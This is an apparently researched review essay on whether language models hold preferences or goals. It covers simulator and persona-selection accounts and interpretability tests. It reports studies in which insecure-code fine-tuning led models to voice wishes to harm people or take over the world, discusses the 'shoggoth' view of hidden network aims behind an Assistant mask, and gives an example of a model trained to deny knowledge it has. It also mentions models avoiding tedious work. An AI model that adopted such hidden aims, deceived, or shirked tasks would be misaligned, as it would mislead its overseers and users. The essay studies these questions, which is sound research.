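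Other experiments that Wang and colleagues review found that what models say doesn't always match what they do. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models state nearly identical values but often behave differently. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work, but this had no reliable effect. If a utility scale described what a model works towards, offering it a preferred outcome should have had more effect on its work.

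Some of the gap between models' stated values and their choices may come from forcing them to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares models' rankings of abstract values with their choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas, and in some conditions lets them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Without those options, a model that would have given one of these answers can appear to have a preference. Even when a model acts on its choice, the choice is limited evidence of a motive, because a system that experiences no effort gives up nothing by choosing the longer task.

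### A simulator of many characters

The coherence of a model's choices doesn't show whose preferences they express. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various politicians, changing only the name in the prompt and keeping the model's parameters the same. The utilities inferred from its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13.

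This result fits the simulator account, which the pseudonymous writer janus proposed in 2022 and Shanahan and colleagues developed in 2023. On this account, a model learns many possible characters from its training text and plays one or more of them in a conversation. The best argument for it is that a base model is trained to predict text by people with opposing aims, so acting on one fixed set of preferences would increase its training loss. In the Bayesian terms used for in-context learning, the prompt is evidence about which character is speaking.

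The account predicts that a model's preferences will change with the character, and that they needn't be consistent when the prompt doesn't specify a character. The results for the politicians support the first prediction. The second has some support too, since the only base model that Ajayi and colleagues tested passed on 10.1% of curves, the lowest score of any model. But they scored it directly from its probabilities, which may have exposed small falls that wouldn't show up in 20 written answers.

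### A model of the people who write

Andreas (2022) argued that language models represent the agents behind a text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates the idea with a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the job himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to track what each character knows and wants, and what the author is trying to do.

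The simulator account could be true even if a network imitated characters without representing their aims. If Andreas is right that networks do represent these aims, researchers should be able to find the representations and change what a character does by altering them. Marks and colleagues cite evidence of this for personality traits. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found features that were active on training text in which people were secretive or sarcastic, and injecting these features made a chat model behave the same way. Lu and colleagues found a direction that marks the assistant's character in chat models. They found the same direction in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. These experiments concern broad traits. A stronger test would change what a character such as David knows or wants and check whether only his actions change.

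### One trained character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that post-training selects and refines one of the base model's characters, which they call the Assistant. Users then interact mainly with this character, so its traits predict how the system behaves. Unlike the simulator account, this account predicts stable preferences across ordinary conversations. It also predicts that training a model to do something will make it more like a character who would do that thing.

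Experiments on insecure code support the second prediction. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. This effect disappeared when the training code stayed the same but the user in the prompts explicitly asked for flaws.

Bayes' rule shows why it matters whether the user asked for the flaws. Suppose 1% of the plausible characters are malicious, and a malicious character is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to add flaws that nobody requested. One example of this raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious to 34%, and a second independent example raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for the flaws, both kinds of character would be about equally likely to write them, and the probability would stay at about 1%. Real training is more complicated, and Marks and colleagues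 think it is probably too strong to treat fine-tuning as only this kind of updating.

Another experiment suggests that the preferences may not belong only to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which heads meant solving a dice problem and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water, and ended it just before the result of the coin toss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the acceptable task appeared across 50 versions of the prompt, while the base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

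The text was in the user's voice, so the preference had spread beyond the Assistant's replies. The Assistant's traits may have come to influence everything the network predicts, or the network may have learned to expect events to turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues also consider the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the network has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. In the "operating system" view, at the opposite extreme, the network has no aims and only runs the character, as a physics engine runs a simulated world.

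If the network had strong aims of its own, as the shoggoth view holds, they should also appear outside chats. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a data file, much as a base model might. This is only weak evidence against the shoggoth view, because a network with hidden aims would have no opportunity to act on them in most text.

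Human-like behaviour fits the persona account easily, and its supporters can attribute other behaviour to a network that plays the character badly. Marks and colleagues give this explanation for why models sometimes claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They may be right, but the account is testable only where it predicts in advance which traits will spread, as it does for training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues object that models avoid tedious work, which a helpful assistant should not do. A defender could reply that the Assistant inherits this trait from the many people in the training text who dislike tedium, so the finding hardly tests the account.

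More reinforcement learning could also weaken the account. Networks trained from scratch to play chess and Go pursue winning without human characters to draw on, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *the persona selection model*, the forecast scenario *AI 2027* predicts that large amounts of reinforcement learning will distort the existing character. Marks and colleagues saw no clear sign during 2025 that their account was becoming less useful, but they expect more post-training to create opportunities for other kinds of goals.

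### The objection from missing intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models' sentences have no literal meaning, although readers can still learn from them, because the models lack the intentions that help determine what a speaker says. They use the example "A bat is stuck in the window", which can be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose a speaker believes she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. They think most people would still call her statement false, so her intention must help determine what she said.

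Cappelen and Dever, and Mandelkern and Linzen, defend a different view, that a model can refer to things by deferring to the people who use the words. People refer to Aristotle this way without having met him. The word "bat" is difficult for this view because the community uses it for both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, so general usage doesn't settle which one a particular use refers to.

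Choice experiments can't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection, because it makes no predictions about which text a model will write. Experiments on a model's internal states are relevant to the premise that models lack intentions. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a planned rhyme before writing the line, and when researchers changed that representation, the line ended differently. Researchers could similarly look for a state that represents the animal before the model writes "bat", and test whether changing only that state alters the rest of the text. Such a state would function partly like an intention, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that it refers to real bats.

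If they are right, a model that answers "A" in a forced choice isn't stating a preference. Wang and colleagues' tasks partly avoid this problem, because a model that converts 80 temperatures instead of 160 has done less work, whatever its words mean.

### Useful descriptions and internal goals

Two systems can show the same apparent preference for different reasons. In an example from Marks and colleagues, training makes a model deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might be playing Alice, who knows the results and lies, or it might have switched from Alice to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who answers truthfully. A follow-up question about an event in 2023 could distinguish the two cases, because Bob wouldn't know about that either.

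If the results on tedious tasks predict which work a model will avoid, a company that needs a model for data entry can use them without settling such questions. A claim about goals needs more evidence. Marks and colleagues loosely define agency as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. The strongest evidence would come from intervening on the goal alone and finding that the model then pursued a different end by suitable means. Researchers have done something similar for single concepts by swapping J-lens vectors, and for traits by injecting features.

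Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the choices of a simulated assembly of US citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But it named its highest-utility option on only 36.6% of open questions before this training and 30.0% afterwards. For this small model, the utilities fitted to forced choices were weak predictors of what it chose when it could answer freely.
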